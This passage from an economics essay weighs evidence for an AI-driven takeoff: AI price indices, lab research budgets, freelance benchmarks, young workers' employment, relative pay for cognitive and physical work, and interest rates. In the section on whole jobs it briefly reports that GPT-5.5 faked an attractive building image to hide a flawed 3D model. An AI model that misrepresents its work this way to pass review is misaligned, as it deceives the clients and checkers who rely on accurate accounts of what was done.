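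AI may be contributing to progress even if the rate is constant. If ideas are getting harder to find, research effort has to grow just to keep progress steady, and AI may be supplying part of that growth. Timing also weakens Naam's objection. OpenAI's agents began to put in more hours than its researchers only in the summer of 2026, and a new model takes months to develop. Steady progress up to September is therefore good evidence that no strong acceleration had begun by early 2026, but much weaker evidence about the effect of the agents that arrived later that year.

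### Computing and staff in research budgets

The split of a laboratory's research budget could show automation sooner than benchmarks do. If AI systems take over researchers' work, spending should shift from salaries to the computing that runs those systems. Budget shares also indicate how much each input contributes, because a company that spends its money well adjusts its purchases until an extra dollar buys as much research from staff as from chips. If such a company spends 10% of its research budget on running AI agents, 10% more agent work raises its total research effort by about 1%.

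Cunningham and colleagues use this reasoning to estimate e, the extra research effort from one more index point. According to studies they cite, one point is worth as much as running roughly 15% to 30% more copies of an AI system. They multiply that percentage by the agents' share of the research budget to get e. For e to reach the 15% threshold, agents would have to take up half of the budget if the 30% figure is right, and all of it if the 15% figure is right. The studies are several years old, and the threshold would be lower if algorithms improve faster than the paper assumes.

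Over a year of 250 working days, OpenAI's median researcher uses about $150,000 of AI services at customer prices. The heaviest tenth of users each use more than $7,000 a day, or at least $1.75 million a year, which is several times the base salaries in Thinking Machines Lab's visa applications. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices.

The share of a laboratory's budget that goes to computing is a poor substitute for the share that goes to AI agents. Laboratories buy chips for experiments and training in a boom as well as in a takeoff, and higher chip prices can raise computing's share without any automation. Bidding wars for researchers lower it by raising the share that goes to staff. The agents' share avoids some of these problems, but no laboratory publishes it. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the part of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown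 100-fold in six months. Because the starting point is unknown, this could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

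## The falling price of cognitive work

AI laboratories give work to AI agents when the agents do it faster or more cheaply than staff, and other employers can make the same comparison for tasks such as checking contracts or preparing accounts. In a takeoff, the price of cognitive work should fall towards the cost of running the computers that do it, and firms should buy far more of it. AI has become cheaper, but estimates of how fast its price has fallen range from 7% a year to 900-fold a year, mainly because researchers measure the prices of different things.

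### Tokens, test scores, tasks and hours

Companies sell AI by the token, a piece of text that is usually a few letters or a short word. Suppose a model costs $5 per million tokens and uses 200,000 of them to attempt a job that takes a person an hour. Each attempt costs $1. If half the attempts fail, the model does an hour's worth of human work for $2, not counting the effort of finding the failures. A new model then comes out that costs half as much per token, uses four times as many tokens and never fails. Each attempt now costs $2, but because none fail, a completed job still costs $2 even though the token price has halved.

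Most researchers measure how much it costs to reach a given test score with AI, such as 75% on a set of science questions, because a computer can mark the answers. The cost of having AI do the equivalent of an hour of human work matters more for a takeoff, but it is harder to measure because someone has to decide what a person would charge. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of AI agents on office tasks, uses the actual price of a task where one exists and otherwise averages three experts' estimates.

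### Prices per token

A simple average of token prices combines cheaper models with better ones, without adjusting for what they can do. Silicon Data, a data company, publishes a daily index that stood at 97 cents per million tokens on 1 September 2026, according to *À performance égale, le coût de l'IA chute*. But a million tokens from a 2026 model can do far more than a million from a 2023 model.

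Statisticians have two standard ways of allowing for this, and *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) applied both to prices from January 2025 to July 2026. A matched-model index follows each model's own price from month to month. It fell by only 7% a year because companies seldom cut the price of an existing model. Instead, they release a better one at a similar price, and the index does not count that improvement.

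The alternative is a hedonic index, which estimates what a given level of quality costs in each month:

log(price) = a + b × capability + month effect

Here b measures how much more a capable model costs than a weak one, and the month effects track price changes at constant capability. Zhu measures capability with a scale fitted to thousands of benchmark scores. The hedonic index fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the index's whole fall came from better models.

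The size of the fall depends heavily on the capability scale. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones behaved as if some models had seen the questions in training. When Zhu left those six out, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but in one version of the calculation the estimated annual fall shrank from 59% to 32%. The index can change even when the ranking doesn't because it depends on how much better one model is than another.

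The fall was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when cheap, capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

### The price of a test score

Other researchers look for the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites an example from Stanford's AI Index, in which matching GPT-3.5's performance cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. Epoch AI applied this method to six benchmarks and found that the price fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the target score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year.

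These figures use the price per token, so they don't reflect changes in the number of tokens a model needs. In September 2026 Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI published *The Plunging Price of Thought*, which also accounts for the number of tokens. For five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, they found the cheapest model able to reach each score at each date (Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* describes the method). The cost of reaching a given score fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. With OpenAI's o3 model, reaching a certain score on the science test GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question.

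AI abilities get cheaper fastest when they are new. The price of achieving a given score fell by about 66% a quarter just after a model first reached it, and by 32% a quarter two years later. One possible explanation, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, is that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up. If so, part of the measured fall would come from shrinking profit margins rather than cheaper production.

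Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) separate these causes in *The Price of Progress*. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available token price, then estimated how the cost of a given score changed over time. The cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Many companies can offer models that anyone may download and run, so these models should sell for little more than they cost to provide. After allowing for cheaper hardware, their prices still fell about threefold a year, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better algorithms.

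Hardware contributed much less. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 chip does about 37 times as much computing per dollar as its 2016 P100, an improvement of about 1.5-fold a year.

| Index | Product | Period | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | A token from the same model | 2025–2026 | 1.08-fold |
| Zhu, hedonic | A token at constant capability | 2025–2026 | 1.7-fold |
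| Gundlach and colleagues | A test score, counting tokens used | 2024–2025 | 5 to 10-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | A test score, counting tokens used | 2023–2026 | 13-fold |
| Epoch AI, earlier index | A token from the cheapest model with a given score | 2021–2025 | 9 to 900-fold |

Much of the gap in the table comes from different assumptions about what customers buy. Zhu averages over all models on sale, whether or not anyone buys them, while Emberson and Roodman assume a customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. Few real customers do that, but they don't choose at random either. For 56 models with usage records for 2025, Zhu found that prices fell sevenfold when every model counted equally and about 22-fold when popular models counted for more, though with a very wide margin of error.

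How fast the price falls also depends on the score. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the highest range of scores on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 31 each year, and the price of reaching the lowest by a factor of only 1.7. They say their estimate is lower than Epoch AI's earlier one because they count the extra tokens that recent models use, leave out the first years of the market, and have many more models for each benchmark.

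The price per completed task is the least certain. Zhu multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model needed for a fixed set of tasks. Over the full period from April 2025 to July 2026, the estimated price per task rose by 36% a year. With a seven-month moving window, which gives results from September 2025, it rose by more than 100% a year. With a thirteen-month window, which gives results from March 2026, it fell by 38% a year. None of these trends differs reliably from zero. The token counts all date from the summer of 2026, so the calculation can't detect any earlier change in how many tokens a model used. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result that an earlier version of the paper reported.

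### Dearer models, harder tasks

The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell, but Gundlach and colleagues report that the cost of running the best models on the same benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The best models had become larger and wrote much longer reasoning before they answered. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending per question.

The philosopher Toby Ord raised the concern that if the most capable AI keeps getting more expensive, it could cost too much to replace human workers. Epoch AI replied that harder tasks often need more steps, so part of the extra cost comes from doing more work. It is therefore useful to compare the cost of AI with what a person would charge for the same task.

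Redwood Research compares the cost of using AI models and people on tasks at METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. On tasks of that length, the best models cost roughly 3% as much as a person, and this percentage has not risen as the tasks have become longer. Price is therefore a much smaller obstacle on these tasks than the models' 50% failure rate.

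### Decades of cheaper computing

Computing became vastly cheaper during the twentieth century without any takeoff. Nordhaus says the cost of a computation fell 53% a year from 1940 to 2012. That would make computing about 10^23 times cheaper, which is implausible. He probably means that a dollar bought 53% more computing each year, equivalent to a price fall of about 35%. The Epoch AI report gives nearly the same growth in computing per dollar, 1.51-fold a year from 1940 to 2001. Even on this reading of Nordhaus's figure, computing became about 20 trillion times cheaper by 2012, yet economic growth did not accelerate.

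A cheaper product contributes to growth roughly in proportion to its share of the economy:

contribution to growth ≈ (sales of the product ÷ total output) × annual fall in its price

For large price falls, the last term must be a natural logarithm, so a 1.53-fold fall counts as 43% and a 13-fold fall as 256%. If computing made up 1% of the economy, its falling price would add about 0.4 percentage points to growth each year. Computing would have to take a growing share of spending to add more.

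AI prices are falling far faster than computing prices did, but AI is still a tiny share of world output. The annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, about $137 billion, is around 0.13% of the total. If prices fall 13-fold a year, as Emberson and Roodman found, AI would add about 0.3 percentage points a year to world growth. With Zhu's figure of 40% a year, it would add less than 0.1. If AI sales reached 4% of world output and prices were still falling 13-fold a year, AI would add about 10 points, which would be a takeoff. The share of spending therefore matters at least as much as the speed of the price fall, and it is much easier to measure.

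### When AI takes a larger share of costs

Spending is price times quantity, so AI's share of costs rises only if use grows faster than the price falls. Suppose a law firm spends $100,000 a year on AI, or 1% of its costs. If the price of AI falls tenfold and the firm's other spending stays the same, AI's share rises only if the firm uses more than ten times as much AI.

| Change in use | AI spending | AI's share of costs |
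|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | $100,000 | 1.0% |
| Use rises fivefold | $50,000 | 0.5% |
| Use rises twentyfold | $200,000 | 2.0% |

If use rises fivefold with every tenfold fall in price, the firm's AI spending halves each time and soon becomes negligible, as happened with many uses of computing. If use rises twentyfold, spending doubles each time, and after five such price falls the firm spends $3.2 million on AI, or 24% of its costs, provided its other spending has stayed the same. The firm gets much more work done by AI in both cases, but its AI spending grows only if use rises more than tenfold for each tenfold fall in price. This is the same condition as an elasticity of substitution above 1 in Nordhaus's model.

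So far, spending has risen. Anthropic's revenue grew about 14-fold in a year, so its customers' use of AI increased much faster than prices fell, whichever price index is right. On a smaller scale, the freelance marketplace Upwork (2026) reports that the number of new contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13%. Total earnings therefore rose by about 65% (1.9 × 0.87 = 1.65).

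Supply may limit how fast use grows. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If better algorithms also cut the computing needed for each task to a third, as Gundlach and colleagues' estimate suggests, the chips could do about 14 times as much work of the same difficulty, which is less than twentyfold growth in use would require.

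An investment boom would also raise the spending share while customers were still experimenting or AI companies were selling below cost. In a takeoff, prices might stop falling for a time, because a chip shortage could raise chip rental prices and keep AI work expensive as demand for it surged. The flat prices that Zhu found in early 2026 are consistent with such a shortage, but also with a gap between new models. The spending share is therefore better evidence than the price, but it becomes convincing only if customers keep buying after prices stop falling.

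### The steps people still do

The human steps that hold back software releases also limit how far the cost of a job can fall, because people's time does not get cheaper when tokens do. If AI does a part a of a job and makes that part k times cheaper, the cost of the whole job falls by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − a + a/k)

If AI does 80% of a job for free and the rest is unchanged, the job's cost falls fivefold. If the job used to cost $100 and AI does its 80% at a tenth of the former cost, the job now costs $28, of which $20 pays for the human part. Another tenfold fall in the price of AI brings the total down to $20.80. If AI instead stays at a tenth of the former cost but does 90% of the job, the total falls further, to $19.

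Checking the AI's work can use up even these savings. Suppose a freelancer charges $200, an AI attempt costs $6, and checking the result takes $40 worth of the client's time. If the attempt fails, the client has spent $46 and still has to hire the freelancer.

| Chance that AI succeeds | Expected cost to the client |
|---|---|
| 16% | $214 |
| 50% | $146 |
| 95% | $56 |
| Reliable enough to skip checking | About $6 |

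When the AI has a 16% chance of success, a client is better off going straight to a freelancer, even though the AI attempt costs 97% less. Her largest proportional saving comes last, when she no longer has to check the AI's work. The price of cognitive work could therefore fall slowly for years and then drop very fast in one occupation after another, as AI becomes reliable enough for clients to trust it.

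### Whole jobs

AI that reliably completed whole jobs without supervision, for less than the human wage, would be a much stronger sign of a takeoff than cheap tokens. Firms could then expand without hiring, so labour would no longer limit growth, at least for work done at a computer. Token prices could easily fall during a boom that ends in disappointment, but such a disappointment would be unlikely if AI could do whole jobs at that price, because customers would have good reason to pay for it.

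*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test, using 240 paid projects from Upwork freelancers in fields including architecture, video, 3D modelling and data analysis. The median project had a price of $200 and the median time was 11.5 hours, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. Human judges compare an AI agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

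At the launch in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Fable 5 attempted only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to it, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the others. More capable models have come out since.

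A sixfold rise in well under a year is fast, and this benchmark is harder to game than a multiple-choice test. But a client still could not rely on an agent that fails five times out of six. The index's measure of savings overstates what automation would save in practice, because it counts a failed project as a saving of zero. A client who tried AI first would have paid for the attempt and the checking as well as for the freelancer.

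AI can't yet take over the checking. When AI systems judged the projects, according to The Decoder, they scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high. A proper check means opening the files in professional software, which agents do badly. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while the 3D model remained flawed, and anyone who checked only the picture would have missed the flaws.

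Even a score of 100% would not mean that AI could replace most office workers. Scale AI excluded projects that required contact with the client, physical work or long-term evaluation, so the remaining projects have a clear brief and a definite end. But employees have to work out what is needed, ask colleagues and change plans. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were the most capable models on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI is one small research organisation with demanding work, so the models might do better elsewhere.

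The freelance market offers evidence from actual purchases. Upwork's managers said in early 2026 that AI was reducing demand for contracts of $500 or less, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). In the first half of the year, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for all projects. In 2025, postings fell by 32% in writing and 20% in translation, where chatbots are strongest, but also in nine other categories out of twelve. A general fall of that size could partly reflect a weak economy or clients moving to other platforms.

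Many of these clients presumably now use a chatbot for work they used to buy from freelancers, and spend some of their own time writing the instructions and judging the results. Larger projects have not disappeared in the same way. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that projects involving AI had larger budgets and took more hours. Both companies have an interest in that finding, but it is consistent with partial automation, where cheaper AI can increase demand for the steps people still have to do.

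## Pay for cognitive and physical work

Translators and copywriters already compete with chatbots, but plumbers do not. If AI made work done at a computer cheap while robots stayed clumsy, physical work would become the scarce input, and its pay should rise relative to pay for cognitive work.

### How relative pay depends on supply

Suppose the economy uses two inputs, cognitive work C and physical work P, and C includes the work that AI does. In a competitive market their prices are related by

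pay per unit of C ÷ pay per unit of P = b × (C/P)^(−1/σ)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two and b is a constant. If σ is low, extra designs and plans are worth little without more people to carry them out, so the price of cognitive work drops steeply as its supply grows.

Suppose AI doubles the supply of cognitive work and the supply of physical work stays the same. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −2 and relative pay falls to a quarter of its starting level. If σ is 2, the exponent is −0.5 and relative pay falls to about 71% of its starting level. The last two columns of the table assume that each input earned half of all income at the start.

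| σ | Relative pay per unit of cognitive work | Change in cognitive pay per unit | Change in physical pay per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% of its old level | −56% | +78% |
| 1 | 50% | −29% | +41% |
| 2 | 71% | −15% | +21% |

We lack good estimates of σ for this split. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, borrow an estimate below 1 that measures how easily manufacturers replace labour with capital. Katz and Murphy's 1992 estimate for American workers with and without degrees is about 1.4. At that value, doubling cognitive work would cut its relative pay to 61% of its previous level. But degrees are a rough proxy for cognitive work, since many people without degrees work at computers and many graduates don't.

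Some models predict a falling premium for cognitive work because of what they assume. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), for example, assumes that AI complements manual work better than cognitive work, so its result is not independent evidence for the prediction.

Nordhaus's simulation treats all workers as alike. If we divide them into skilled and unskilled, the effect on pay depends on which group computers can replace. If computers can replace only unskilled workers, an unskilled worker can't earn more than it costs to have a computer do the job. That cost keeps falling, while skilled workers become the scarce input and their pay soars. If computers can replace only skilled workers, unskilled workers gain instead. For most of the computer age, economists worried about something like the first case. Cheap AI with poor robots would be closer to the second, but the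 match is loose because some skilled work is also physical. Kording and Marinescu count surgery and classroom teaching as physical work because both have to happen in person, even though they take a great deal of thought.

### Why office pay might hold up

The formula gives the price of a unit of work, but a worker's pay also depends on how many units she produces. Suppose C doubles because AI makes every office worker twice as productive. If σ is 2, the price per unit falls to 71% of its previous level, but she produces twice as much, so her pay rises by 41% relative to a manual worker's. If σ is 0.5, her relative pay falls by half. If C doubles instead because firms run AI systems alongside the same staff, she produces only as much as before, so her relative pay falls by the same percentage as the price.

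The effect also depends on which tasks AI takes over. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks, who both lost routine tasks to computers. Accounting clerks kept the harder part of their work, so there were fewer of them but they earned more. The work left to inventory clerks needed less expertise, so more people could do it and pay fell. Some workers could also gain because AI companies need them. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), firms that use AI and firms that build it both need workers who complement it, and those workers' wages rise throughout the transition.

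Office workers can also change jobs. An economy might have 60 office workers and 40 manual workers, with AI adding as much cognitive work as the 60 office workers do. If σ is 0.5 and nobody changes jobs, pay per unit of cognitive work, relative to physical work, falls to a quarter of its old level. If 20 office workers move to manual jobs, C ends at 100 and P at 60, and relative pay falls only to 81% of its old level, because much of the adjustment happens through job changes instead.

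Kording and Marinescu model the extreme case, in which people move freely between the two kinds of work. Wages are then the same in both sectors, so they compare the number of people in each instead of comparing wages. In their model, automation can lower wages only if the share of workers in cognitive jobs falls. Even then wages may rise, because automation also makes the economy more productive. In their baseline simulation, wages first rise and then fall as automation spreads, but if the stock of AI capital doubles every six months, wages rise throughout.

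Some physical jobs are much harder to enter than others. An American electrician usually spends four or five years as an apprentice, whereas a warehouse can train someone in days. Displaced office workers would therefore push down pay in warehouses and delivery long before they affected electricians' pay, and average pay for manual work could stay flat while pay in the licensed trades rose substantially.

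### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could affect and divided them into five groups.

Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by 6%.

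Firms mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The fall in their employment was concentrated in occupations where people have Anthropic's Claude do tasks for them. Employment of young workers did not fall in the same way in occupations where people mostly use Claude to help with their own work.

The prediction implies fewer beginners in office jobs and more in manual ones, but this age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample. In a takeoff, the gap should reach older workers too. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) describes how automation would devalue each worker's skills as it passed that worker's level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that among 26- to 30-year-olds, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 5 to 7 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth, depending on which firms they include. Only the larger figure is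 statistically distinguishable from zero. For workers over 30, the differences are small. A growing gap among people in their thirties would be much better evidence of a takeoff than a further widening among beginners.

AI may not explain the whole 19%. Early in the pandemic, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose relative to the least exposed, then fell back to about its pre-pandemic position by November 2022. That reversal is not part of the 19%, but it shows that employment in the two groups can diverge for reasons other than generative AI. Employment in jobs that need a degree may also have weakened for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar numbers of graduates, the shortfall in the most exposed fifth shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. The lower figure may understate AI's effect, because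 AI could be hurting graduates by replacing what they learned at university.

The gap is also much smaller in a national survey than in the ADP sample. Between 2022 and 2024, the youngest workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 points behind the least exposed fifth in the ADP sample, but only 2 points behind in the survey, where the margin of error includes zero.

Unemployment among new graduates shows little sign of harm from AI. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate to study people aged 22 to 25 whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree. They focused on June to August 2026 because graduates look for work in summer, when their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. The rate did not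 spike compared with the previous four summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two points but didn't change the result.

The two studies can both be right, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a restaurant is counted neither in the exposed occupation nor among the unemployed. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the losses, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%. *Class of 2026*, from the Washington think tank EPI, reports that unemployment has risen over the last three years among young people both with and without degrees, which suggests a weak job market for all beginners.

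### Remote work as a rival explanation

Remote work spread through the same occupations shortly before generative AI did. Beginners are harder to supervise and teach over video calls, so firms may prefer to hire people with experience. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) tests this explanation with data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025.

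Taken alone, a two-standard-deviation increase in exposure to either AI or remote work goes with a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler include both, the effect of remote work remains and that of AI shrinks sharply, often to something indistinguishable from zero. For example, financial analysts have high exposure to remote work and construction carpenters have low exposure. By 2025, the junior share of new hires for analyst jobs had fallen by about one hire in twenty relative to carpenter jobs, with senior people hired instead.

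The timing supports their explanation. The Harvard economist David Deming notes in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that the New York Fed also links unemployment among young graduates to remote work and finds that AI doesn't explain it.

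Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could in the ADP data and got a different result. AI exposure still predicted a lower junior share after they accounted for remote work. They also found the divergence among jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records, while Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and advertisements, and the two teams defined junior workers differently.

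The two causes are hard to separate because the rankings of occupations by AI exposure and by remote work have a correlation of 0.77. I think remote work explains the start of the decline better than its continuation, since the gap in the ADP data was still growing in 2026, long after most firms had settled their rules on working from home. But even if AI caused all of the recent widening, that wouldn't by itself show a takeoff, because firms could also hire fewer beginners under ordinary growth.

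### Employment has moved more than pay

The relative-pay formula concerns wages, which so far show little sign of an effect from AI. In the ADP data, base pay followed similar trends in occupations more and less exposed to AI, and starting pay for young new hires showed no clear relationship with exposure.

Employers rarely cut pay, so when they need fewer people they tend to stop hiring first. If a firm's demand for junior analysts would justify salaries 10% lower, but it keeps its old salary scale, it hires fewer analysts and the pay statistics don't change. Average pay can even rise when a firm stops hiring beginners, because the remaining workers have been there longer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this by following workers who stayed at the same firm. These workers' pay grew slightly more slowly in jobs exposed to AI, though at all ages. Base pay also leaves out bonuses and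 shares, which make up a large part of income in many exposed occupations.

Other studies disagree about wages. Lambert and Schindler cite an estimate by Azar and colleagues that starting wages for junior positions fell 6.3% at exposed firms, and a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found little effect on earnings two years after ChatGPT's release. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent negative effect of AI exposure.

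### Graduates and non-graduates

The graduate wage premium, the extra pay that people with degrees earn, is the easiest measure of relative pay to track. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median full-time worker aged 25 or over with only a bachelor's degree earned 67% more than one with only a high-school diploma in 2019, 68% more in 2022 and 66% more in 2024.

A fall of two points is small, and other things could explain it. By Katz and Murphy's elasticity, the supply of graduate work would have to rise by less than 2% relative to other work to cause it, and ordinary growth in the number of graduates could easily produce that. Low-paid workers also got unusually large raises after the pandemic, when employers were short of staff. And figures for 2024 can't reflect the much more capable AI agents of 2026.

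The premium is also an imprecise measure of pay for cognitive work. Nurses and teachers have degrees but work in person, while many call-centre staff and bookkeepers have no degree and do work that AI can do. If AI lowered pay for both accountants and call-centre staff, the premium might hardly change. Comparing jobs that people can do entirely at a computer with jobs they must do in person would match the theory more closely.

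### Electricians and data centres

Pay in the building trades is an imperfect test of whether AI is raising the value of physical work relative to cognitive work. Electricians have to wire a building on site, but an investment boom also raises their wages by increasing demand for them to build data centres.

Suppose data centres increase a region's demand for electricians by 20%. Training takes years, so a 10% rise in pay brings in only 5% more electricians, mostly from other regions, and makes other customers cut demand by 5%. Pay must therefore rise by about 20% for supply to match demand. Electricians earn this higher pay whether or not the data centres make a profit, but the increase shrinks when construction ends or more people complete their training.

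National figures showed no such surge by 2024. The median American electrician earned $60,240 in May 2022 and $62,350 in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The increase was 3.5%, compared with 4.6% for software developers and 6.9% for all occupations. Most of the AI spending came later, and a sharp rise would appear slowly in these figures because the Bureau bases each one on three years of surveys.

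Construction workers appear to earn more on data-centre sites. A staffing executive estimated that those who moved to data-centre projects often earned 25 to 30% more than before, the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025. They may work longer hours or live away from home, and the best workers are the most likely to be offered these jobs, so pay for the same work has probably risen by less.

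Comparing regions and occupations would help to separate a boom from a takeoff.

| Measure | Construction boom | Takeoff with poor robots |
|---|---|---|
| Electricians' pay near data-centre sites | Rises | Rises |
| Electricians' pay far from the sites | Rises a little | Rises |
| Nurses' and car mechanics' pay | Hardly changes | Rises |
| Office pay relative to in-person pay | Hardly changes | Falls |
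| Electricians' pay after construction slows | Falls back | Stays high |

In a hypothetical example, electricians' pay rises by 12% in counties with data-centre projects and by 4% elsewhere. Pay rises by 4% for nurses and mechanics and by 3% for office workers. The 8-point difference between counties is the effect of local construction. AI replacing cognitive work could account for at most the 1-point difference between in-person and office jobs.

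The comparison is imperfect because electricians travel to where the pay is best, which raises wages in the places they leave. Retirements or tighter immigration rules can also raise pay in many manual occupations at once. The evidence for an AI effect would therefore be stronger if relative pay fell most in the office jobs where AI does the work most reliably. Quarterly US employment records give average pay by county and industry, so researchers could compare pay at electrical contractors near the sites with pay at those farther away. However, these records don't separate electricians from the firms' office staff.

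A shift from the boom pattern to the takeoff pattern would probably show up in other data, such as labour productivity. Soto and colleagues find that productivity has followed fairly steady trends both in industries more exposed to AI and in those less exposed. They conclude that the American evidence in mid-2026 fitted a phase of building, with no broad displacement of workers yet.

### When robots improve

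The advantage of physical work would last only until machines could do it too. Suppose AI has doubled the supply of cognitive work, and robots then raise the supply of physical work to four times its original level. C/P is now half its original level, and if σ is 0.5, pay per unit of cognitive work relative to physical work rises from a quarter of its original level to four times the original. Electricians who had gained from the shortage would see their pay fall relative to that of office workers, even though AI was still doing as much office work as before.

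But the pattern may not fully reverse if AI keeps spreading too. In the model in *Artificial intelligence and the skill premium* (2023), skilled workers earn the most when there are many robots and little AI, and the gap between skilled and unskilled pay narrows when both are plentiful.

Physical workers would have the advantage for longer if their jobs were much harder to automate than cognitive ones. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an illustration in which machines can do cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. Labour's share of income stays near 50% between those dates, then falls to zero. The illustration assumes that physical work needs ten million times as much computing as cognitive work, and that computing grows by about 20% a year. If computing quadrupled every year instead, physical workers would have the advantage for under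 12 years rather than about 80.

Robots also need more than computing. In Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak expects production costs to keep robots from getting cheaper as fast as software does. He sees no clear reason why the difficulty of the tasks robots can perform should grow much more slowly than it does for software, but he knows of no data on this. If robots caught up within three or four years, pay for physical work could stop rising before the rise fully showed up in figures that average three years of surveys.

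## Why real interest rates should rise

Interest rates can change as soon as investors expect AI to do people's work, while pay changes only once AI has begun to do it. The relevant rate is the real rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. If a lender gives up $100 of spending today and a year later can buy what $103 buys now, the real rate is 3%. A takeoff should raise the real rate because people would save less and companies would want to borrow more.

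### Less saving

Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save, because an extra dollar will mean less to her then. Someone who expects humanity to die out has even less reason. If many people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract funds.

Economists express this in a formula called the Ramsey rule. With the risk of extinction as a separate term, it is

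r ≈ ρ + γg + x

where r is the real interest rate, g is the annual growth of consumption per person and x is the annual probability of human extinction. Impatience, ρ, is the yearly return people would want just for waiting if nothing else in their lives changed. The remaining symbol, γ, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, a person who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much. If γ is 2, she values it a quarter as much.

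Each term is a loss that interest must cover. The lender loses ρ by waiting, and x because she may die before she can spend the money. If her consumption grows by 2% and γ is 1, each dollar she gets back is also worth 2% less to her than the dollar she lent.

With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth at 2% and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. If growth were certain to be 30%, the rate would be 31%. An extinction risk of 5% a year would raise the 3% rate to 8%, but so would a rise in growth from 2% to 7%, so a high rate alone isn't enough to tell whether investors hope for a takeoff or fear that AI will kill them.

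### More borrowing

Companies borrow to buy equipment as long as it earns more than the loan costs. The annual return on capital is roughly

capital's share × (Y/K) − d

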